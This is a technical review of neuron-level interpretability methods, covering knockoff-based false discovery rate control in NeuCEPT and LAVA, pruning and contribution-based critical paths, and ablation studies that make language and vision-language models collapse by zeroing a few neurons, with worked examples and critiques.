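The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of selections that are false, where the fraction counts as zero if the method selects nothing. One minus this rate is the expected precision, which is why Vu and colleagues describe NeuCEPT as having a precision guarantee. When the method selects neurons from a layer, a selection is false if the neuron is null, meaning that it adds no information about the logit once all the other neurons in the layer are known. Under mild conditions, the non-null neurons are exactly the Markov blanket.

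The method works in four steps:

1. For every neuron, generate an artificial variable called a knockoff, without looking at the logit. Swapping any set of neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged.
2. Fit a model that predicts the logit from the neurons and the knockoffs together, and measure how much it relies on each. In a penalized linear regression, for example, the measure can be the size of the coefficient.
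3. Subtract the knockoff's importance from the neuron's importance to get the statistic $W_j$.
4. Select every neuron for which $W_j$ reaches a threshold.

A null neuron has no advantage over its knockoff. Its $W_j$ is therefore as likely to be negative as positive, and Candès and colleagues prove that the signs for all the null neurons behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Nobody knows how many null neurons have $W_j \ge t$, but about as many should have $W_j \le -t$. Counting all the neurons at or below $-t$ gives a cautious estimate, since a few of them may not be null. Let $N(\cdot)$ be the number of neurons that meet a condition. For a target rate $q$, the threshold is the smallest positive $t$, among the absolute values of the statistics, that satisfies

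$$\frac{1+N(W \le -t)}{N(W \ge t)} \le q$$

Suppose a layer has ten neurons with $W$ values of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, −3, 2, 1 and −1, and the target rate is 0.2.

| $t$ | Neurons with $W \ge t$ | Neurons with $W \le -t$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The first ratio below 0.2 is at $t = 4$, so the threshold is 4 and the method selects six neurons. Vu and colleagues omit the minus sign in the rule's numerator, presumably by mistake, since the rule as printed would select no neurons in this example.

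Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either no neurons or at least five when the target false discovery rate is 0.2, and either none or at least ten when it is 0.1. If a prediction depends on only three neurons, NeuCEPT can't return just those three at either rate. Candès and colleagues also describe a version without the 1, which can select fewer variables but only controls a modified form of the false discovery rate.

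### Critical neurons that the method misses

NeuCEPT's guarantee on the false discovery rate doesn't limit how many critical neurons it misses, since a method that selected nothing would have a false discovery rate of zero. The theorem doesn't limit misses either. It implies that a false selection relative to $S_l$ is also false relative to $M_l(Y)$, so the bound on false selections carries over to $S_l$. But $S_l$ may contain neurons outside $M_l(Y)$, which the method never looks for.

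Which neurons the knockoff method misses depends partly on how it measures importance. Candès and colleagues use the example of exclusive-or, where each of two variables looks irrelevant on its own but a test of conditional independence can find both. The test finds them only if its measure of importance allows for interactions. If two neurons determined the output this way, a linear regression would give both coefficients near zero, so neither would stand out from its knockoff. The method would miss both neurons, although its guarantee on false selections would still hold.

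### The distribution of the activations

Unlike most statistical tests, Model-X knockoffs assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the variables. They do require the joint distribution of the variables, which is needed to generate exact knockoffs. This requirement is reasonable in genetics, where researchers have good models of how variants occur together and often have outside data. For a layer of a neural network, researchers have to estimate the distribution from recorded activations.

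The usual approximation treats the variables as Gaussian. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the knockoffs have the same covariance among themselves, and their covariance with the real activations is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\tilde{Z}) = \Sigma - \mathrm{diag}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a list of nonnegative numbers, one per neuron. Larger values make a neuron and its knockoff less alike, which makes it easier to tell whether the model depends more on the neuron than on the knockoff.

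Candès and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when the estimated distribution is wrong, and left theoretical guarantees to later work. In one simulation with Gaussian variables, a covariance estimate that was off by nearly 50% gave almost the same results as the true covariance, and the false discovery rate never exceeded its target of 10%. The rate also stayed within its target on real genetic data with simulated outcomes. These results are encouraging, but activations can look very different from either kind of data. For example, after a ReLU, a neuron may be exactly zero on most inputs and vary widely on the rest.

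The difference is even greater in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), which applies knockoffs inside the small language model Pythia-70M. The variables are the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any input. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The output variable was the review's true label, positive or negative, not the model's own output. At a target rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 features.

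The knockoffs were Gaussian, but the feature with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff of such a feature is almost never zero, so a classifier could treat the two differently even if the feature were null. The guarantee requires the signs to behave like fair coin tosses, and in that case they would not.

The method does not limit the number of relevant features it misses, so it does not support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no information relevant to the task. The features with the most negative statistics also need not be "misleading", although the study suggests they are. Among hundreds of null features, some will get large negative values by chance, and the threshold rule relies on this.

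### When the Markov blanket is not unique

The theorem that simplifies NeuCEPT's search assumes that each layer has only one Markov blanket for the output. Vu and colleagues follow common practice in assuming that the necessary conditions hold. The assumption fails when one neuron duplicates another. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, but the logit depends on the first and the second has no outgoing weights. Either neuron makes the logit independent of the other, so there are two smallest sets. An exact search could return the second neuron, which has no effect on the output, and the result would still satisfy the definition of a Markov blanket.

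The theorem also fails in this case. The backward search might choose one duplicate while the search for the output's blanket chooses the other, so neither set would contain the other. Without this containment, a bound on one kind of false selection doesn't imply a bound on the other kind.

This failure can occur without exact copies. Candès and colleagues give an example with two independent Gaussian variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a third variable $X_3 = X_1 - X_2$, and an outcome that depends only on $X_1 + X_2$. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so any two form a smallest set. If these were neurons and the next layer computed only $X_1 + X_2$, then $X_1$ and $X_3$ would still form a valid blanket, because $X_1 + X_2 = 2X_1 - X_3$.

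Candès and colleagues regard such cases as pathological and avoid the ambiguity by testing whether each variable is null, meaning that it adds no information once the others are known. All three variables are null by this definition, and so are both duplicate neurons, including the one that the logit depends on. Adding even a tiny amount of independent noise to the third variable restores a unique answer, with the first two relevant and the third null. But the smaller the noise, the harder it is to find that answer from a sample.

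The reason is how the knockoffs are constructed. A common choice is to set $s$ for every variable to 1 or twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, whichever is smaller. For two neurons with activations scaled to a variance of 1, this gives the following values.

| Correlation between the two neurons | $s$ | Correlation between each neuron and its knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
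| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

If two neurons are perfect duplicates, every knockoff is identical to its real neuron, so every $W_j$ is zero and the method selects nothing. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026), which uses knockoffs to choose a network's input variables, requires a positive definite covariance matrix, which rules out exact duplicates. With this choice of $s$, one pair of near-duplicates makes the method less sensitive for the entire layer, because all the neurons share the same $s$. Choosing a separate $s$ for each neuron reduces the problem but takes much more computation.

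An approximate distribution can hide the duplication. If a researcher adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to make it invertible, the knockoffs of two identical neurons are no longer exact copies. The method may then select either neuron or both, but it has no information to distinguish the neuron the network uses from the one the network ignores.

Candès and colleagues put highly correlated genetic variants into clusters and tested one representative of each. Researchers using a similar approach for neurons would report that at least one neuron in a group matters, without claiming to know which.

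### The definition in a deterministic network

The definition of a null variable comes from settings where chance partly determines the outcome. In a trained network, a layer determines the logit exactly, and this changes which neurons count as null. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of 500 activations, none of which can be determined from the other 499. Even with the other 499 held fixed, the logit changes with each activation unless its weight is zero. Every neuron with a nonzero weight therefore belongs to the Markov blanket, however small its contribution. If all 500 weights are nonzero, no selected neuron can be a false discovery, so even 20 neurons chosen at random would have a false discovery rate of zero.

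Wide layers can have the opposite problem. If a layer of 500 tanh neurons receives its input from a layer of 100, any 499 of its activations usually determine the 100 inputs, and therefore the remaining activation. Every neuron is then null, so selecting any of them is a false discovery. Exact knockoffs would be identical to the real activations, so the method would select nothing.

Neither extreme matches the moderately sized lists that a practical method is supposed to produce. Gaussian knockoffs capture only linear relationships, so they differ from the real activations even where an exact nonlinear relationship exists. Weak contributions also cannot be detected in a limited sample. The size of a critical set therefore depends on the approximation and the number of inputs as well as on the network. The neurons NeuCEPT selects are better described as those that detectably contribute to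 variation in the logit than as the smallest set that holds all the information about the logit.

### Finding different mechanisms behind one prediction

NeuCEPT's second step uses the critical neurons to divide the inputs of one class into groups. Vu and colleagues assume that a hidden variable $C$, whose values they call mechanisms, determines how the network produces each prediction. In their goldfish example, pictures of a single fish and pictures of a shoal may produce different activation patterns in the classifier, Inception-v3. An unsupervised clustering algorithm groups inputs that produce similar activations in the critical neurons, and each cluster stands for one mechanism.

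A good set of neurons for this purpose should leave little uncertainty about $C$, a property that Vu and colleagues call explainability power. They argue that neurons chosen by ordinary attribution scores may lack this property. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on every goldfish picture may contribute a lot to each prediction, but it can't help distinguish pictures of a single fish from pictures of a shoal.

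However, a neuron can carry information about the mechanism without carrying any about the logit. Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 10 on pictures of a single fish and 0 on pictures of shoals, a second neuron does the reverse, and the logit is their sum. The network uses a different neuron for each kind of picture, but the logit is always 10, so neither neuron carries any information about it and the Markov blanket is empty. NeuCEPT can detect different mechanisms only if the logit also varies within the class.

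Clustering algorithms usually return groups even when the data vary smoothly. Two clusters of goldfish pictures could therefore reflect two mechanisms or two ends of a single range. They could also reflect a difference that the network represents, even though it then processes both groups of pictures in the same way.

### Tests with known mechanisms

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of an ordinary trained network, so Vu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to contain mechanisms they knew in advance. They call this prior-knowledge training. For example, a network that labels digits as even or odd could first learn to recognize all ten digits, so that it reaches the label "even" through separate representations of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A method that finds mechanisms should then separate the "even" predictions by digit, although the network outputs only "even" or "odd".

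They scored the clusters by entropy, the uncertainty about an input's built-in mechanism that remains once its cluster is known. If a class has two equally common mechanisms, a perfect division scores 0 bits, clusters with a 90–10 mixture score 0.47 bits, and clusters unrelated to the mechanisms score 1 bit. NeuCEPT consistently recovered the built-in mechanisms on both data sets.

This is a stronger test than judging by eye whether the clusters make sense, but built-in mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones. In the digit example, each mechanism corresponds to a visibly different kind of picture, so clustering the pixels, or the activations of all the neurons in a layer, might separate many of the digits too. A harder test would use a network trained to process similar pictures in different ways.

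Vu and colleagues also compared NeuCEPT with attribution methods and measured ablation curves, which show how the network's performance changes as more of the selected neurons are disabled. They report that NeuCEPT's neurons strongly influence the predictions. This evidence is separate from the guarantee on the false discovery rate, which concerns statistical dependence and involves no intervention on the network.

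### Unreliable diagnoses of pneumonia

The most practical application of NeuCEPT is to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Vu and colleagues examined 2,978 of its pneumonia predictions, 60.6% of which were correct. NeuCEPT found a subgroup of 150 predictions of which only 36.7% were correct. In CheXNet's own heatmaps, they found that the false alarms were generally based on features outside the lungs.

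The unreliable subgroup's low precision is unlikely to be due to chance. The precision of a random group of 150 would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and this subgroup's precision is 24 points below the average. But the subgroup is small, so excluding it would raise the precision of the remaining predictions to only 61.9%.

The difference in precision could also arise simply because NeuCEPT sorted the predictions partly by confidence, which a doctor could read directly from the output. The critical neurons are the ones that carry information about the logit, so clusters based on them will tend to separate predictions with high logits from those with low ones, and a network is usually right more often when its logit is high. Comparing the subgroup with equally confident predictions outside it would show how much the critical neurons add beyond confidence. The heatmaps are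 some evidence that they add something, although a network may also be less confident when it relies on features outside the lungs.

### LAVA and retinal images

Yousefzadeh, Tran and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to medical images in *Neuron-level explainable AI for Alzheimer's Disease assessment from fundus images*. A fundus image is a photograph of the retina, whose blood vessels may show early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The data came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and included 100 images from 61 people diagnosed with Alzheimer's after their first visit and 100 images from 80 people of similar age and sex without the disease. The team trained VGG-16 networks to distinguish the two groups using maps of the blood vessels. The networks averaged 71.4% accuracy on images held out from training, with a best result of 75%.

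The adapted method, LAVA, keeps NeuCEPT's objective but not its knockoffs. Yousefzadeh and colleagues give two reasons. Retinal images are so similar that the activations have low variance, which makes it hard for any neuron to pass the test. Constructing knockoffs for a wide layer also requires inverting a very large matrix. With 200 images and thousands of neurons, the sample covariance matrix cannot be inverted without modification.

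LAVA instead fits a linear support vector regression, which gives every neuron in a layer a coefficient. It then repeatedly discards the neurons with the smallest contributions, up to 1,000 at a time, until 20 are left. Repeating this for seven layers in each of five cross-validation networks gives about 700 selected neurons, including repeats. The formula for LAVA's objective uses the class label as the output variable, whereas NeuCEPT uses a logit.

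The guarantee does not apply to this procedure. LAVA always returns 20 neurons per layer, whether the layer has two informative neurons or 2,000, and it does not control the share of false selections. Yousefzadeh and colleagues argue that neurons with more mutual information are more likely to survive the elimination. This holds at best for information that a linear predictor can use, so the method could discard both neurons of a pair that is informative only through their exclusive-or.

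They next grouped the 200 images into seven clusters by the activations of the selected neurons. Three clusters contained only images from people with Alzheimer's disease, three contained only images from people without it, and one was mixed. They arranged the clusters from healthiest to most severe and found that scores on three cognitive tests, along with the density and complexity of the blood vessels, followed the same order. They conclude from this that the clusters represent stages of the disease, although the networks learned only two labels.

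Six unmixed clusters are surprising for networks that misclassify more than a quarter of new images. The clusters are probably unmixed because each network had trained on most of the 200 images and partly memorized their labels. The order of the clusters is also weak evidence for stages. The data included no clinical severity ratings or brain scans, and the researchers replaced missing test scores with the average for the person's diagnostic group. Yousefzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the limited cognitive tests and the possible influence of other factors, such as genetics.

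To check that the selected neurons depend on what the network has learned, they replaced its weights with random ones and ran the selection again. The Jaccard index between the old and new selections (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.008 in one layer and zero in all the others. They take this as proof that LAVA finds neurons critical to the output. But two random choices of 20 neurons from a layer of 4,096 share only 0.1 neurons on average, so a method that picked neurons arbitrarily would pass the same check.

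## Critical neurons defined by pruning, contribution and removal

Unlike NeuCEPT, removal-based methods identify critical neurons by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. Some prune neurons until only those necessary for a prediction remain. Others estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output, or search for the few neurons whose removal damages it most.

### Pruning a network down to one prediction

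Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, look for the fewest channels (feature maps) of a convolutional network that leave its prediction for one image intact. There are far too many subsets of channels to try them all, so they multiply each channel $k$ by an adjustable gate $\lambda_k \ge 0$ and minimize

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

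Here $p_i$ is the probability that the original network gives to class $i$, and $q_i$ is the gated network's probability for the same class. The first term is smallest when the two networks agree, and the second pushes the gates toward zero. The output variable is the model's own prediction, so the method works for mistakes as well as for correct answers.

Every gate starts at 1. The method runs 30 steps of gradient descent and, among the steps that preserve the predicted class, keeps the gates from the one with the lowest loss. The channels whose gates are above zero form the critical path. Gates can rise above 1, up to a limit of 10, so the pruned network may amplify some channels far beyond their original strength to compensate for the signal lost from others.

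On ImageNet images, the method kept an average of 13.5% of the channels in VGG-16. Two simpler methods, which removed channels or weights in order of size, still had about 89% left when the prediction changed. All three methods preserve the predicted class by design, so removing critical channels from the full network gives better evidence. When Wang and colleagues zeroed the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates (about five of the network's roughly 4,000 channels), accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. Zeroing all the critical channels reduced accuracy almost to zero.

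The network might need these channels for every picture. Zeroing one picture's critical channels while the network classifies pictures of other classes would test this. The paths do at least differ between pictures. In later layers, pictures of the same class have similar gates. Among pictures of tench, a kind of fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it.

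### Silent neurons that pruning activates

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues object that a pruned network can give the right answer through neurons that the original network did not use. Removing an active neuron changes the inputs to the next layer, which can activate neurons that the removed neuron was suppressing.

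For example, in a network with four neurons, $A$ and $B$ both have an activation of 1. In the next layer, $C$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A-2B)$, $D$ copies $B$, and the output is $C + D$.

| Neurons kept | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ and $D$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both pairs preserve the output with two neurons, so the pruning objective rates them equally. But in the full network, the output comes entirely through $B$ and $D$, while $C$ is inactive. The path through $A$ and $C$ exists only because pruning removed $B$.

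To show how many originally inactive neurons pruning can keep, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately bad pruning algorithm. It repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the output, skipping any neuron that is inactive at that step. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and removed 90% of the neurons, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive in the original network.

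Wang and colleagues' method did much better, with about 8% of the selected neurons originally silent when the gates started at 1. The pruning objective therefore permits the 69% result, although the published method does not produce it. Random starting values between 0 and 1 led the method further from the originally active neurons, so its success depends partly on a starting value whose importance Wang and colleagues did not discuss.

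### Ranking neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the response instead. The simplest measure is how much the output $\Phi$ changes when a neuron's activation $a_j$ becomes zero. Testing every neuron separately would be slow, so they estimate the change from the gradient:

$$c_j = \left|a_j \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

In the four-neuron network, this gives $B$ and $D$ a score of 1 and $A$ and $C$ a score of 0. A silent neuron always scores 0 because its activation is 0.

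The gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss neurons that can compensate for each other's removal. Suppose two neurons have activations $A$ and $B$, both equal to 1, and the output is $A + B$, capped at 1. A small change to either neuron has no effect, so both score zero, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. Khakzar and colleagues' other measure applies integrated gradients to hidden activations, as Zhu and colleagues did for image-text models. It averages the gradient for a neuron as all the layer's activations rise together from zero to their actual values, then multiplies that average by the neuron's activation.

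In this example, the output grows during the first half of the rise and then stays at 1, so each neuron gets a score of 0.5. The scores in any layer add up to the change in output from zeroing the whole layer. Khakzar and colleagues therefore rank neurons from all layers together. *NPC* (2022) instead ranks neurons by contribution within each layer and keeps the top ones with positive scores. The number it keeps depends on the network and on a parameter the researcher chooses.

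In the first of two main tests of the selected paths, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximized the network's response with every neuron outside a path switched off. For a picture of figs, paths with 2% of the neurons produced images of the figs when the neurons were chosen by contribution. Most of the paths chosen by pruning produced something like noise, but those from Wang and colleagues' method with gates that started at 1 did not.

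*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* then made heatmaps from the paths. It froze every neuron outside the path at its original activation and measured how the output responded to each pixel through the path alone. It evaluated the heatmaps with the same remove-and-retrain test as the study of InputIBA, using several amounts of removal. Its appendix gives the area under the resulting accuracy curves, where a lower value means that the removed pixels mattered more.

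| Source of the heatmap | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the whole network | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Path chosen by activation times gradient | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Path chosen by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |

Restricting the gradient to a path of high-contribution neurons clearly improved the heatmaps, to about the level of Grad-CAM. This suggests that the selected neurons respond to important parts of the picture. A path of randomly chosen active neurons would be a useful comparison, because restricting the gradient might help by itself. The test also cannot show that a path is enough to produce the prediction, because freezing the other neurons at their original activations leaves the output unchanged for any path.

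### A handful of neurons that language models need

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their search has two stages:

1. Add strong random noise to the vectors that represent a 30-token text, and repeat this 100 times. Score each neuron by how much its activation changes on average.
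2. Zero the highest-scored neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until the model's perplexity is ten times as high as before.

The first stage measures how sensitive a neuron is to the input. Only the second stage tests whether the model's output depends on that neuron.

The search found between 3 and 45 critical neurons in each model. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

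| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | $6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Llama 3.3's result is much worse than random guessing because the damaged model gives high probability to wrong tokens. It answered every simple question with a string of slashes or backslashes. Qin and colleagues also tested the damaged Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek models on seven benchmarks, and all three scored zero on every one.

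When asked for the capital of France, the DeepSeek model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two, and 0.000005 with all three.

Qin and colleagues also zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in each of two small Llama models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing any one neuron raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, and zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Any one of the four was enough to prevent a collapse, so they seem to back one another up. Qin and colleagues conclude instead that the neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which each depends on the others, but in that case losing one should disable the rest.

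Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are in the first and last few layers. Most are single entries in the output vector of a feed-forward block, so they are not quite neurons in the usual sense. The block computes thousands of hidden activations and combines them into this shorter vector, which it passes to the rest of the model. Zeroing one entry therefore removes a weighted sum of contributions from many hidden neurons.

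Their claim that three neurons "out of over 1.1 billion" can disable a model also depends on an unusually broad count of neurons. Their figures imply about 226 million neurons in Llama 3 8B, but its feed-forward blocks have about 459,000 hidden neurons in total. The critical set is a tiny share by either count.

### Collapse in vision-language models

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found a similar weakness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They zeroed its neurons in order of activation size. Zeroing four entries in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, or five at an earlier stage inside the blocks, was enough to make the language part of the model collapse. The same neurons were responsible for all ten kinds of object in the test pictures, and all were in the second and second-to-last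 of the 32 layers. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

Lu and colleagues had to zero 17–30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures. The model still wrote fluent text, so perception and language can fail separately.

Lu and colleagues had to zero between 1,000 and 14,400 feed-forward outputs, depending on the object, before InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, collapsed. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA. However, they ranked InstructBLIP's neurons by activation times gradient and LLaVA's by activation alone. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, ranking by gradient failed to find the critical neurons, and zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons did only limited damage. InstructBLIP could therefore have a small critical set that Lu and colleagues' ranking missed.

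### Neurons that work together on one behaviour

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) search for small groups of neurons that a model uses for particular behaviours. They studied Llama 3.1 8B with ten million prompts, in four steps:

1. For each prompt, score every hidden neuron by its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction. Keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
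2. Connect two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Divide the resulting network of connections into groups, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. Set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appear in the lists for more than 20% of prompts.
4. Test each community on new prompts by zeroing neurons at the last token and measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new next-token distributions.

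A community must pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers. Zeroing the community must produce a divergence of at least 0.7, which shows that it is necessary. Zeroing all the other feed-forward neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, must produce a divergence of at most 0.2, which shows that the community is sufficient within those layers. Zeroing the community along with those other neurons must produce a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this third test, almost any group would count as sufficient in layers the prediction did not need.

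One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". On 8,000 prompts that end in "an", zeroing these six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, produced a median divergence of 0.053. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", and the model without the community predicts "crucial".

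Removing any one neuron from the community has little effect. With all other neurons in the six layers already set to zero, the divergence stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 on average over 100 prompts. The most effective neuron, in layer 14, recovered most of the prediction by itself, but the others could make up for its removal. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Whether removing neurons one at a time reveals a group therefore depends on how redundant the group is.

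Shilov and colleagues found that communities of up to 128 neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least 12 layers on 3.3%. In a smaller comparison, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% for communities with neurons shuffled among them. Most prompts therefore remain unexplained, and those counted as explained may have only one layer explained. The tests leave the attention heads and the other layers intact. They also affect only the last token, so the method misses groups that work across several positions.

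In the same comparison, ranking neurons by activation alone gave communities that covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. Activation alone was enough to find the neurons that make LLaVA collapse, but finding neurons for a specific behaviour required the gradient of the prediction.

### Explaining a prediction or keeping the model working

An explanation of a prediction should account for why the model gave that output and not another. The "an" community explains why the model predicted "essential" rather than "crucial", but not why it predicted "essential" rather than "important", which also starts with a vowel.

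Qin and colleagues' critical neurons do not explain why a model gives one answer rather than another, because the model needs them to work at all. It needs the same neurons to answer "Paris" and to answer "Portuguese" to a question about Brazil. Qin and colleagues found the same three critical neurons in the DeepSeek model with 16 different texts, in five languages. In both the Llama and Qwen families, zeroing the neurons found in one model also made related models with different training collapse.

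The practical difference is the effect on unrelated predictions. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in "an". This is good evidence that the community is specific, although Shilov and colleagues tested it only on prompts where at least one member ranked in the top five of its layer. A direct check would also measure the damage on random prompts.

Wang and colleagues and Khakzar and colleagues find a path for each picture, so their paths come closer to explaining one prediction. But a path can include neurons that are necessary for every picture as well as neurons specific to that one. Comparing the paths for many pictures would help separate them. Shilov and colleagues do something similar when they set aside the always-on neurons. The always-on neurons could be related to the neurons that Qin and colleagues found, but they are hidden neurons,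 while most of Qin and colleagues' are outputs of whole blocks.

### Zero, mean or noise

Which neurons count as critical also depends on what replaces their activations. Setting an activation to zero removes the neuron's output entirely. Replacing it with the neuron's mean over many inputs keeps the average output but removes its variation between inputs. Replacing it with noise of the same mean and spread keeps the amount of variation but removes its link to the current input.

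Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and three neurons feed directly into the cat logit. The table shows how replacing each neuron changes the logit for a cat picture.

| Neuron | Effect on the cat logit | Change with zero | Change with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always has an activation of 10 | raises it by 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 on cats, 0 on dogs | raises it by 4 on cats | −4 | −2 |
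| 0 on cats, 4 on dogs | lowers it by 4 on dogs | 0 | −2 |

Zeroing activations makes the constant neuron look the most important, although it has the same activation for every picture and cannot help distinguish cats from dogs. It also makes the dog detector look irrelevant, although the cat logit is high partly because that neuron is inactive. Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean instead makes the constant neuron look irrelevant and the dog detector look important.

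Using noise instead of the mean would give the same average changes in this table, because the logit is a simple sum. The results can differ if a later neuron has a threshold. For example, the cat detector has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If a later neuron fires only when it receives more than 3, the mean never activates it, but Gaussian noise with that mean and standard deviation does about 31% of the time.

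Khakzar and colleagues justify the choice of zero by arguing that a ReLU neuron detects a feature, so an activation of zero means that the feature is absent. The dog detector shows that a feature's absence can also be evidence. But the objection to pruning does not depend on this argument, because a neuron that fires only after pruning did not play the same role on the original input. The justification for zero is weaker in language models because the outputs of a feed-forward block are weighted sums that can be positive or negative, so zero has no special meaning.

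Qin and colleagues tested other replacements for the critical neurons' activations, but only multiples of the original values. The table shows perplexity for different multiples.

| Factor | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

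Qin and colleagues take these results as support for zeroing, since it does the most damage, but the most damaging replacement is not necessarily the most informative. Reversing the sign of the activations did far less harm than removing them. If later layers depended on the sign, reversing it should be very harmful, so these models seem to need mainly the size of the activations.

Normalization could explain this. Before most computations, these models divide a vector by its root mean square. If one entry is 1,000 and the other 99 are about 1, the root mean square is about 100. Zeroing the large entry makes the others 100 times larger after the division, while reversing its sign doesn't change them. Qin and colleagues report evidence against this explanation. Removing normalization from one layer at a time did not prevent the collapse, and they measured an average change of exactly zero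 in the normalization values. The zero is hard to interpret because an intervention that completely changes a model's output should change some of the values inside it.

Replacing the critical neurons' activations with their means would be a more useful test. If the model then worked normally, it would need only the neurons' average activations, and they wouldn't help explain individual predictions. If it still collapsed, their variation would matter too. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that used mean replacement to find neurons that adjust a model's confidence without directly determining its prediction.

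Shilov and colleagues' results also depend on zeroing, particularly in the sufficiency test, which zeroes tens of thousands of neurons at once. This removes the average output of whole layers as well as what they compute about the prompt. With mean replacement, more communities might be sufficient, because the rest of the layer would keep its average output. Fewer layers might count as necessary for the same reason, so the 10.3% coverage could rise or fall.

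## Whether the informative neurons are the ones the network uses

A removal test and an information measure can select different neurons in the same network, whatever the test uses to replace the activations. A network of four neurons shows the main ways this happens.

### Four neurons and one output

The correct output is a bit $s$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neuron A's activation equals $s$, and neuron B is a copy of A. Neuron C's activation also equals $s$, but no later neuron takes it as input. Neuron D's activation is always 1. A neuron counts as on if its activation is above 0.5, and the network outputs 1 if D is on and at least one of A and B is on.

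The intact network always predicts the true label, so information about the label is the same as information about the prediction. The table compares that information with the network's accuracy after four kinds of change.

| Neurons changed | Information about the output | Accuracy with zero | Accuracy with the mean | Accuracy when always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 50% |
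| B | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 1 bit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| D | 0 bits | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A and B together | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 50% |

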